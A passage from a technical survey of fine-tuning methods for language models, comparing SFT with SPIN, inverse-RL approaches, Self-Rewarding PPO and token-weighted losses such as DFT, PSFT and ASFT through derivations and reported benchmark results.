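Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DEFT*, try to make such methods more efficient by counting tokens. They compute how often each token appears in the preferred answers of a dataset and subtract how often it appears in the rejected ones. For the pumpkin pair, "bursts" would get a positive value, "magnet" a negative one, and "the" a value near zero. They multiply each token's value by the average log-probability the model gives it while processing an answer, and sum the results. A low total means the model does not yet favour the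 preferred vocabulary, so they assume the model has more to learn from that example. DEFT keeps the 5% of examples with the lowest totals and adds the total to the training objective of PRO or DPO. The signal is very crude, because a count of single tokens cannot distinguish "the pumpkin bursts" from "the pumpkin never bursts".

It still worked well. The team trained the pretrained Llama 3 8B on two versions of HH-RLHF, one with the original pairs and one that added a ChatGPT answer for each prompt. The figures are average scores from a separate reward model.

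| Method | Original pairs | With ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.4 | 69.6 |
| PRO | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| PRO with DEFT | 59.5 | 71.9 |
| DPO | 57.7 | 70.6 |
| DPO with DEFT | 61.6 | 72.7 |

Training time fell from nearly 49 hours to just over three. Most of the improvement came from selecting examples. When the data included ChatGPT's answers, PRO trained on the selected 5% scored 71.6 without the extra term in the objective, and adding that term to PRO on the full dataset changed nothing. Zhu and colleagues did not compare DEFT with PPO.

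The largest difference in the table came from adding ChatGPT's answers to the training data, which raised plain SFT by 16 points, far more than any change of method did. With those answers included, PRO's ranking term added a tenth of a point. ChatGPT, like the teacher model for s1, had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

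## The view that demonstrations already contain a reward signal

Filters, labels and weights all need a judge to score the answers. Some researchers think a developer can do without one, because every demonstration already implies a comparison. An answer written by a skilled person is probably better than the model's own answer to the same prompt, so a developer can sample an answer from the model and treat it and the demonstration as a preference pair without anyone labeling them.

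Sun's *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives practical reasons for relying on demonstrations. Preference labels can be very noisy, and people's choices may rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model that turns them into rewards. Privacy rules can also stop a developer from showing data to outside annotators or sending it to a commercial model. Demonstrations tend to be higher quality, and researchers in robotics and self-driving cars have long trained systems on them.

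Plain SFT may not make the best use of demonstrations. It trains the model only to continue the demonstrators' text, but in use the model has to continue its own, where one odd choice can lead to others that never appeared in training. A language model can easily practise continuing its own text without the physical world or simulator that a robot needs, because choosing a token only adds it to the text. The developer can sample as many answers as needed and train a classifier to tell them from the demonstrations. If $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the demonstrators' distribution and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's, an ideal classifier's log-odds for an answer are $\log\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$. The log-odds are positive for answers that the model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often, so they can serve as a reward. Researchers call this approach adversarial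 imitation learning.

### SPIN step by step

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a version that needs no separate classifier. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has already been through SFT and repeats three steps:

1. The current model $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt in the demonstration dataset.
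2. A copy of the model, $\pi_\theta$, trains to prefer the demonstrated answer $y$ to $y'$.
3. The copy becomes the current model for the next round.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a game. The new model tries to tell the demonstrators' answers from the old model's, and the old model tries to write answers that pass for the demonstrators'. Let $f(x,y)$ be the new model's confidence that an answer came from the demonstrators. The opponent should maximise its expected $f$, minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_t$. This is the RLHF objective with $f$ as the reward, so its solution is proportional to $\pi_t\exp(f/\lambda)$. Turning the solution around, as DPO does, gives $f=\lambda\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, which lets one network play both parts. The loss is

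$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-\lambda m}\big)\big],\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}$$

At the start of a round the two models are identical, so $m=0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69, for every pair. Suppose the demonstration has the pumpkin bursting and the model's own answer is the magnet one. If training raises the log-probability of the demonstration by 5 and lowers that of the model's answer by 5, then with $\lambda=0.1$ the margin $\lambda m$ is 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

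Chen and colleagues considered a linear loss, $-\lambda m$, but it has no lower limit, so continued training would drive the confidence in $y'$ towards minus infinity. The logistic loss flattens out once a pair is well separated.

One prompt in the SPIN paper is about how most commuters travel in Southampton. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about having no current data and names buses. The SFT model's answer gives made-up percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer includes a similar disclaimer about lacking recent statistics and describes the options without percentages.

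### Why SPIN cannot pass the demonstrators

Chen and colleagues prove that the process settles only when the model's distribution equals the demonstrators'. If a round finds the exact minimum of the logistic loss, the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The table applies this to three pumpkin answers, with invented probabilities.

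| Answer | Current model | Demonstrators | Next model, $\lambda=2$ | Next model, $\lambda=1$ | Next model, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pumpkin bursts | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| The ball punches a hole | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Too many factors are unknown | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With $\lambda=1$, one round takes the model all the way to the demonstrators' distribution, and with $\lambda=2$ it takes the model part of the way. With $\lambda=0.5$ the model overshoots, and by the same formula the next round would return it exactly to where it began. Smaller values would produce growing swings. Actual training stops well short of the exact minimum, so it may not swing like this, but the formula supports Chen and colleagues' advice to raise $\lambda$ as the model approaches the demonstrators.

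The target is the same for every value of $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits the model's performance, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes SPIN as recovering a policy that performs at the level of the demonstrations. RLHF has no such limit in principle, because a labeller can recognise that an answer is better than any they could have written.

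### The results on Zephyr-7B

The starting model was a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a collection of about 200,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from the same collection and ran four rounds of SPIN. The model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics, rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. The first round added 2.66 points to the leaderboard average, the second added 1.32, and the last two together added about one. More epochs of SFT on the full collection added less than a point. Extending the first round improved the model less than starting a second one, so fresh samples seem to matter.

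Chen and colleagues also compared SPIN with a DPO model that started from the same checkpoint and trained on about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4. On the leaderboard, SPIN roughly matched the DPO model after one round and passed it after two, which is impressive for a method that uses no preference data. However, most of the leaderboard's tests measure whether answers are correct, while the DPO model was trained to produce answers that GPT-4 prefers. The comparison is weak evidence that pairs made from demonstrations can replace judged pairs for matching human preferences.

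Chen and colleagues call the demonstrations human, but OpenAI's Turbo models generated UltraChat's dialogues. As with s1, the student was learning from a stronger model, so the demonstrations were probably better than the student's own answers most of the time.

SPIN's assumption that a demonstration is better than the model's own answer may not hold. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, note that the demonstration may be no better, or partly worse, in which case the pair gives a misleading signal. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which trains models to write spreadsheet formulas, gives an example. If the demonstration is SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, SPIN penalises a correct answer. In theory, SPIN lowers an answer's probability only if the model gives it more often than demonstrators do. But most datasets have only one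 demonstration per prompt, so every alternative appears to be an answer that demonstrators never give. *FormulaSPIN* addresses this by running the formulas to see whether they give the same result, which reintroduces a judge in the form of an automatic check.

### Learning the reward behind the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, use it to learn a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. They look for the reward $r_\theta$ whose best policy makes the demonstrations as probable as possible:

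$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The outer problem is SFT's and the inner one is RLHF's. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference from SFT with a prompt that has three possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, the data contain only the third answer, and rewards must lie between 0 and $R$. The best reward function gives the demonstrated answer $R$ and the others 0. By the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the probabilities are then

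$$\pi(y_3)=\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}},\qquad \pi(y_1)=\pi(y_2)=\frac{1}{2+e^{R/\beta}}$$

With $R/\beta=2$, the demonstrated answer gets a probability of 0.79 and the other two get about 0.11 each. SFT trained to its optimum would give the demonstrated answer a probability of 1. Li and colleagues argue that keeping some probability on the other answers preserves useful knowledge from pretraining. But the other answers keep that probability because the reward is capped, and as $R$ grows, the probability of the demonstrated answer approaches 1. Without a cap, a flexible enough reward function could produce any policy, and the two-level problem would have the same solution as SFT.

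Li and colleagues propose two algorithms. The first trains a separate reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's own answers, then trains the policy on that reward, using about as much compute as ordinary RLHF. The second leaves out the reward model, as DPO does, and contrasts each demonstration with a sample from the policy. SPIN is a special case of the second algorithm in which the model generates new answers less often.

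Li and colleagues' best evidence for a hidden reward signal comes from HH-RLHF, the dataset of chosen and rejected answers. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on chosen answers only and measured the probability it gave to both answers in new pairs. The model gave higher probability to the rejected answers after SFT, but to the chosen ones after either of the new algorithms, although it had never trained on a rejected answer. In their main experiment on this dataset, however, some information about preferences came from a reward model designed to reflect human preferences, which they used to pick the 10,000 best demonstrations. They used the same model to judge the results.

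On the leaderboard, Li and colleagues' second algorithm raised the Zephyr model's average from 59.47% to 61.03%. Two rounds of ordinary SPIN, with the same total training, reached 61.02%, so sampling more often made no real difference. A model with 1.4 billion parameters barely improved, from 37.27% to 37.69%. SPIN's own gain may also be unreliable, since two rounds added 1.5 points in Li and colleagues' experiment but 4.0 in Chen and colleagues', with the same starting checkpoint and number of prompts.

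### The proof that linear SPIN is SFT

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a broader study of why reinforcement learning outperforms offline training, prove that a variant of SPIN is equivalent to SFT. If the loss is linear and the model's answers come from the policy as it currently stands, the expected gradient is exactly the SFT gradient, up to scale. The negative examples cancel out:

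$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]=\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Lowering the log-probability of each answer in proportion to how often the model gives it has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still add up to one. The subtraction in SteerLM 2.0 leaves the average update unchanged for the same reason. This holds for any model and any data. It also applies to the gradient Li and colleagues derive for their second algorithm, as expected, because their outer objective is the SFT objective.

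Defenders of SPIN can reply that it uses a logistic loss. A linear loss gives every pair the same weight, while the logistic loss multiplies each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\lambda m)$. This factor is 0.5 when the margin $\lambda m$ is 0, 0.27 when it is 1 and 0.05 when it is 3, so training concentrates on the prompts where the model still fails to favour the demonstration. SPIN also samples its negative examples from the previous round's model, so the cancellation fails once the new model differs from the old one.

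Neither difference has any effect at the start of a round. The two models are identical at that point, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The first step of each round is therefore, on average, a smaller SFT step, and anything SPIN adds must come from later steps.

The reply does not explain why those later steps should produce a better model. SFT and SPIN both aim to match the demonstrators' distribution, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough model both would do so. Any advantage must therefore come from how each method handles limited data. One possibility is that SFT keeps raising the probability of a demonstration it has already learned, while SPIN gradually stops doing so. Another is that the old samples push the model away from particular mistakes. Li, Zhang and colleagues show that, when rewards are bounded, the linear version minimises the total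 variation distance between model and demonstrators, and the logistic version minimises a KL divergence. Their linear version can differ from SFT because it contrasts demonstrations with the previous round's samples. The choice of distance affects which errors a limited model makes, but it does not imply that the logistic version should score higher on mathematics or truthfulness.

### Later comparisons with SFT

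The effect may also be smaller than the original results suggest. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, repeated the Zephyr experiment with ten tests, and Li, Zhang and colleagues tried SPIN on three other models with four tests. All training runs in the table used 50,000 UltraChat examples. The SPIN figures are for the last round, and the final column gives results for each team's own modified version of the method.

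| Model | Before | SFT | SPIN | Modified SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 38.6 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIN finished within 0.2 points of SFT in every case. On Zephyr, it peaked at 41.1 in the third round and then declined, while SFT on the full 200,000 examples scored 42.0. These results fit the theorem well, even though both teams used the logistic loss.

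Both teams blame instability. Wang, Sun and colleagues observe that the signal fades as the model's answers grow more like the demonstrations. If the two are identical, the loss is constant and any model minimises it. They also found that in nearly half the training examples, the demonstration had gained more probability than the model's own answer but was still less probable. This can happen because SPIN, like DPO, rewards a change in probability relative to the old model, while what the model writes depends on the probability itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues recorded gradients that began at around 10,000 and soon fell to about 0.0001.

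Their remedies differ. Wang, Sun and colleagues drop the reference model and add a second comparison, between the latest samples and answers the model wrote before any self-play. This keeps some signal when the first comparison fades. Li, Zhang and colleagues stop the log-ratios from growing without limit by giving them fixed targets, positive for demonstrations and negative for the model's own answers. The modified versions beat SFT by 0.7 to 2.8 points. Contrasting demonstrations with a model's own answers can evidently help, but the benefit depends on details that the original method lacks.

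### Keeping the demonstrations and returning to reinforcement learning

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, accept that demonstrations contain a reward but use reinforcement learning to pursue it. They first fine-tune a pretrained model $\pi_{\text{PT}}$ on demonstrations to get $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. The reward for an answer is then how much more probable fine-tuning has made it:

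$$\tilde r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{PT}}(y\mid x)}$$

PPO trains the model on this reward, and the developer doesn't have to train a reward model. Unlike SPIN, this method doesn't need a demonstration for each prompt, so a developer with many prompts but few good answers can use all the prompts.

With the SFT model as the reference, the exact solution of the RLHF objective under this reward is a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{PT}})^{1/\beta}$. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of answering that the pumpkin bursts from 0.2 to 0.4, left the answer that the ball punches a hole at 0.3, and lowered the hedge from 0.5 to 0.3. With $\beta=0.5$, one of the settings in the experiments, the best policy gives these answers probabilities of about 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. PPO therefore moves the model further in the direction that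 SFT took it, and unlike SPIN, it does not stop once the model matches the demonstrators. The model could surpass them, but it could equally exaggerate any habit it picked up during SFT.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on Tulu-v2, a mixture of 326,000 demonstrations, and ran PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The average covers instruction-following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and AlpacaEval, which measures win rates in conversation. The last column gives those win rates adjusted for answer length.

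| Method | Average | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 21.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| SFT | 30.0 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| SFT with more epochs | 24.2 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| SPIN | 28.3 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 32.4 | 13.2 | 12.5 |

Self-Rewarding PPO did best overall, while more SFT made the model worse at math. SPIN scored below SFT on average, although Zhang and colleagues describe SPIN as an improvement.

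Some of the gain in conversation probably comes from longer answers. The raw win rate almost tripled, while the adjusted rate rose by about 40%. When the SFT data also included 9,000 answers by GPT-4, PPO raised Mistral's raw win rate from 16.2% to 21.2% but lowered the adjusted rate from 22.6% to 21.7%. The same happened with Llama 3 8B. If the demonstrations taught the model to write longer answers, a reward for moving further in that direction would favour even longer ones.

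Zhang and colleagues also ran PPO on Llama 3 8B with a public reward model trained on preference data. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, accuracy was 28.4% after SFT, 31.1% with the preference-based reward and 41.5% with the reward taken from demonstrations. They give no AlpacaEval result for the preference-based reward, so the comparison omits the test where preference data would be most likely to help. They also warn that their reward generalises poorly if the pretrained model is weak, the demonstrations are bad or the SFT stage has overfitted.

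## The view that the fine-tuning loss is at fault

SPIN and related methods look for extra information in the demonstrations by contrasting them with the model's own answers. A simpler view is that the demonstrations are good enough, and that SFT generalises poorly because its loss gives too much weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this view. Its remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), changes one line of code.

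### The SFT gradient as a policy gradient

Reinforcement learning follows a policy gradient. The model samples an answer, and training raises the answer's log-probability in proportion to its reward. SFT samples nothing, but its gradient is a policy gradient too, and the derivation takes two steps. For a prompt $x$ with the demonstrated answer $y^*$,

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_y\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

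The first step writes the demonstration as a sum over all possible answers, in which every term except the demonstration's is zero. The second multiplies and divides each term by the model's probability of that answer, which turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning techniques may therefore carry over to SFT, and most methods in this family borrow from that field.

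The reward is in effect one divided by the model's probability of producing the demonstration. A demonstration that the model would produce once in 100 tries gets a reward of 100, and one it would produce half the time gets a reward of 2. Wu and colleagues argue that this reward causes very large, unstable updates and makes the model overfit to rare exact matches.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't imply that SFT is unstable. For an answer with probability 0.01, the reward of 100 and the small chance of earning it cancel, and SFT never draws the samples that would make the average noisy. The derivation is more useful for showing how much weight each method gives a demonstration. SFT gives full weight even to an answer the model almost never produces. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a match would scale each demonstration's update by its probability, so the model would learn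 very little from that answer.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

DFT restores the missing factor by multiplying the loss by the probability. For a whole answer this is hopeless, because 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about $10^{-30}$. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the factor to each token separately. With $p_t$ for the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated token at position $t$, the loss is

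$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t\Big]$$

where sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the weight as a constant. Since $p\,\nabla\log p=\nabla p$, DFT maximises the sum of the tokens' probabilities, where SFT maximises the sum of their logarithms.

SFT and DFT differ in how strongly they raise the demonstrated token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability $p$. The gradient that raises the logit has size $1-p$ under SFT and $p(1-p)$ under DFT.

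| Probability of the demonstrated token | Force under SFT | Force under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The gradient for the unlikely token is ten times that for the likely one under SFT, but only about a ninth of it under DFT. DFT's gradient is largest for tokens with a probability near 0.5.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why a token is unlikely. Suppose the demonstration reads "The pumpkin bursts" and the model gives "bursts" a probability of 0.01. If the model was about to write "explodes", SFT mostly trains it on a choice of words, and DFT is right to give the token almost no weight. If the model was about to write that the ball bounces off, "bursts" is the one word worth learning, but DFT still gives it almost no weight. A weight that depends only on probability must be the same in both cases.

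DFT also has a different optimum from SFT. If 60% of demonstrators write "bursts" and 40% write "explodes", SFT's loss is lowest when the model uses the words in those proportions. DFT maximises $0.6p+0.4(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of writing "bursts". This is highest at $p=1$, when the model always writes "bursts". *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a general theory of this, in which weights computed from the model in training progressively sharpen its distribution, while weights computed from a frozen model lead to a fixed target. Wu and colleagues saw the sharpening in practice. After DFT, more of the training tokens had very high or very low probabilities, and those with the lowest were mostly punctuation and function words such as "the".

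### What DFT achieves in mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems, and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. DFT also beat SFT on the other four models, by 1.4 to 13.5 points. When the researchers weighted whole answers by their probability, as the derivation recommends, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.8%, no better than before training. The policy-gradient argument supports this version rather than DFT, so DFT's success needs another explanation.

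Sharpening probably explains part of the difference. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A long solution sampled this way contains a few unlikely tokens, any of which can spoil it, and a sharper model produces fewer of them. Sampling from the SFT model at a lower temperature might recover some of the difference without a new loss function.

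They also tried DFT on the model's own correct answers, which is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a different loss. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generated four solutions to each of 100,000 problems, and about 140,000 solutions passed an automatic check. Ordinary fine-tuning on these reached 24.0%, PPO 28.7%, GRPO 32.0% and DFT 35.4%. It is striking that DFT beat GRPO with a fixed dataset, but the result comes from a single small model and a GRPO run with only four samples per problem.

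### When the model's own probabilities mislead

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), by another team, is the most useful test of the idea. It compared standard SFT to training with a loss of $-p$ per token, which has the same gradient as DFT. It used tasks that pretraining covers to very different degrees, and measured coverage by the average probability that a model gave to the training answers before fine-tuning. The puzzles in the last row use figfonts, in which ordinary characters form large letters.

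| Task | Model | Average probability beforehand | Accuracy before | SFT | $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.9% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.5 | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Figfont puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% |

The mathematics results closely match those of Wu and colleagues, so the gain is real. But it disappears in medicine, and the method fails completely on the puzzles, where almost every token the model needs to learn starts out improbable. Li, Qiu and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained models to follow instructions in languages with little pretraining data, but they found an advantage for $-p$ in programming.

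Li, Qiu and colleagues trace the gain in mathematics to the reduced influence of low-probability tokens, which they regard mainly as noise. Keeping the ordinary SFT loss but skipping every token with a probability below 0.2 raised the Qwen model to 38.2% and the Llama model to 10.3%, about as much as the $-p$ loss did. On a smaller Qwen model, training on only the most probable tenth of the tokens worked best. The exact weight therefore matters little, and a model that is already good at mathematics does better without the low-probability tokens.

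Wu and colleagues also tested DFT on Natural Questions, the test of factual knowledge on which imitators of ChatGPT had done badly. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They advise using ordinary SFT to teach facts. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using synthetic data of controlled difficulty. DFT beat SFT when there were too few examples for their difficulty, but it had a limited capacity to fit very complex data.

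*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares DFT and SFT on subjects outside the training data. For all three models, DFT scored 2 to 4 points below SFT on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 5 to 8 points above it on TruthfulQA. In most of these cases, the DFT model was closer to the untuned model. A loss that skips surprising tokens changes a model less, which protects what it already does well but limits what it can learn.

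Reversing the rule is also risky. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that putting more weight on the hardest group of tokens "points the wrong way" when the task is to change facts a model has learned. It proposes giving each type of token a fixed share of the loss. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* still weights tokens by probability, but it takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the initial model that also receives privileged information. Such a copy might assign "bursts" a high probability even when the model in training does not.

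### Importance-weighted SFT

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the reinforcement learning objective and ask how well SFT approximates it. Let the reward $R$ be 1 for a good answer and 0 otherwise, let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution that the training answers came from before any filtering, and let $u=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{data}}$. Because $u\ge 1+\log u$ for every positive $u$,

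$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}[u\,R]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[R\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is SFT on the good answers, so SFT maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact at $u=1$ and loosens as the policy moves away from the data. When an answer becomes ten times as likely, the true value is 10 and the bound gives 3.3; when it becomes a tenth as likely, the true value is 0.1 and the bound gives −1.3. SFT therefore undervalues concentrating on a few good answers and penalises neglecting one too heavily, much as forward KL does.

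Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound by multiplying each answer's loss by $q/\pi_{\text{data}}$, where $q$ is a second distribution. The bound is then exact when the policy matches $q$. If $q$ stays close to the current policy, iw-SFT gives more weight to good answers that the model has already become more likely to give, so its effect resembles that of DFT.

Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024 with their method, but other teams have found it less reliable. Wu and colleagues ran it for one epoch on their five mathematics models. It scored higher than DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (39.6% against 37.2%) but lower on the other four, and on the smallest Llama it also scored lower than SFT (2.3% against 3.2%). *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that it did slightly worse than SFT on average in medicine and code.

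### Proximal SFT

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow PPO's limit on each step. Their method, PSFT, treats every demonstrated token as having an advantage of 1 and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under a recent copy of the model. With $\varepsilon=0.28$, a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 28%, until the next refresh of the copy. Each refresh starts with the ordinary SFT gradient, so PSFT slows the learning of an unlikely token without blocking it. If every stage stopped exactly at the limit, "bursts" would need about 16 refreshes to climb from 0.01 to 0.5. The refreshes are essential, since a model that kept its initial copy throughout learned little mathematics.

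The team fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on long mathematical solutions and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and seven others.

| Model | Tests | Before | SFT | PSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 38.0 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Other | 59.9 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mathematics | 20.1 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Other | 52.7 | 50.5 | 59.3 |

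Models trained with PSFT learned nearly as much mathematics as those trained with SFT, and PSFT did not damage their other abilities. On Qwen, most of PSFT's lead over SFT on the other tests comes from IFEval, which tests following explicit instructions. SFT cut Qwen's IFEval score from 73.9 to 54.4, while PSFT left it at 73.0. Without IFEval, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Llama. A short phase of ordinary SFT before PSFT gave the best mathematics scores, but it lowered both models' IFEval scores as much as SFT had. PSFT's benefit seems to depend on avoiding large steps throughout training.

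### Anchored SFT

Zhu, Su and colleagues identify a feedback loop in DFT. A token that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 more than doubles its own force (from 0.09 to 0.21), so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data while the model drifts away from its starting point. They prove that DFT gives a tighter bound on expected reward than SFT does, but they argue that the bound loosens again as the drift continues. Anchored SFT (ASFT) adds a KL penalty:

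$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Like SuperHF's penalty, this one mainly discourages large drops in the probability of outputs that were likely before fine-tuning. The team tested ASFT on Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics and on the older LLaMA-2-7B for medicine and code. The figures are average scores after training on 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

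| Method | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 | Medicine, 10,000 | Medicine, 100,000 | Code, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6 | 12.6 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| SFT | 16.7 | 19.2 | 33.4 | 35.7 | 26.4 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 16.8 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 31.9 | – |
| DFT | 27.8 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 19.8 |
| ASFT | 28.8 | 30.5 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |

DFT failed on code and on the smaller medical set, but it outperformed SFT on the larger medical set. (Zhu, Su and colleagues elsewhere give DFT an even lower score on the smaller set, 26.0.) ASFT fixed both failures without losing any performance in mathematics.

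The medical result is hard to interpret. DFT alone made the model worse, and the KL penalty alone left it slightly below where it started. Together they added more than ten points, but using ten times as much data reduced the gain. All three medical tests are multiple-choice. A model that has to stay close to its starting point cannot have gained much new medical knowledge from 10,000 examples, so ASFT may have improved its use of the knowledge it already had. Zhu, Su and colleagues acknowledge that their method still relies on the model's prior knowledge.

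On the same medical tests, ASFT scored nearly as high as DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. DAPO scored 42.3 and GRPO only 32.5. A ten-point gap between two similar algorithms suggests that the GRPO run went badly, so DAPO is the fairer comparison. Running DAPO after ASFT raised the score to 44.1, so reinforcement learning could still add something that the supervised loss had not captured.

### Weighting whole examples

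*PriFT* (2026) lists several more token-weighting schemes, some based on the model's entropy at each position. Two newer methods weight whole examples instead of tokens, but in opposite ways.

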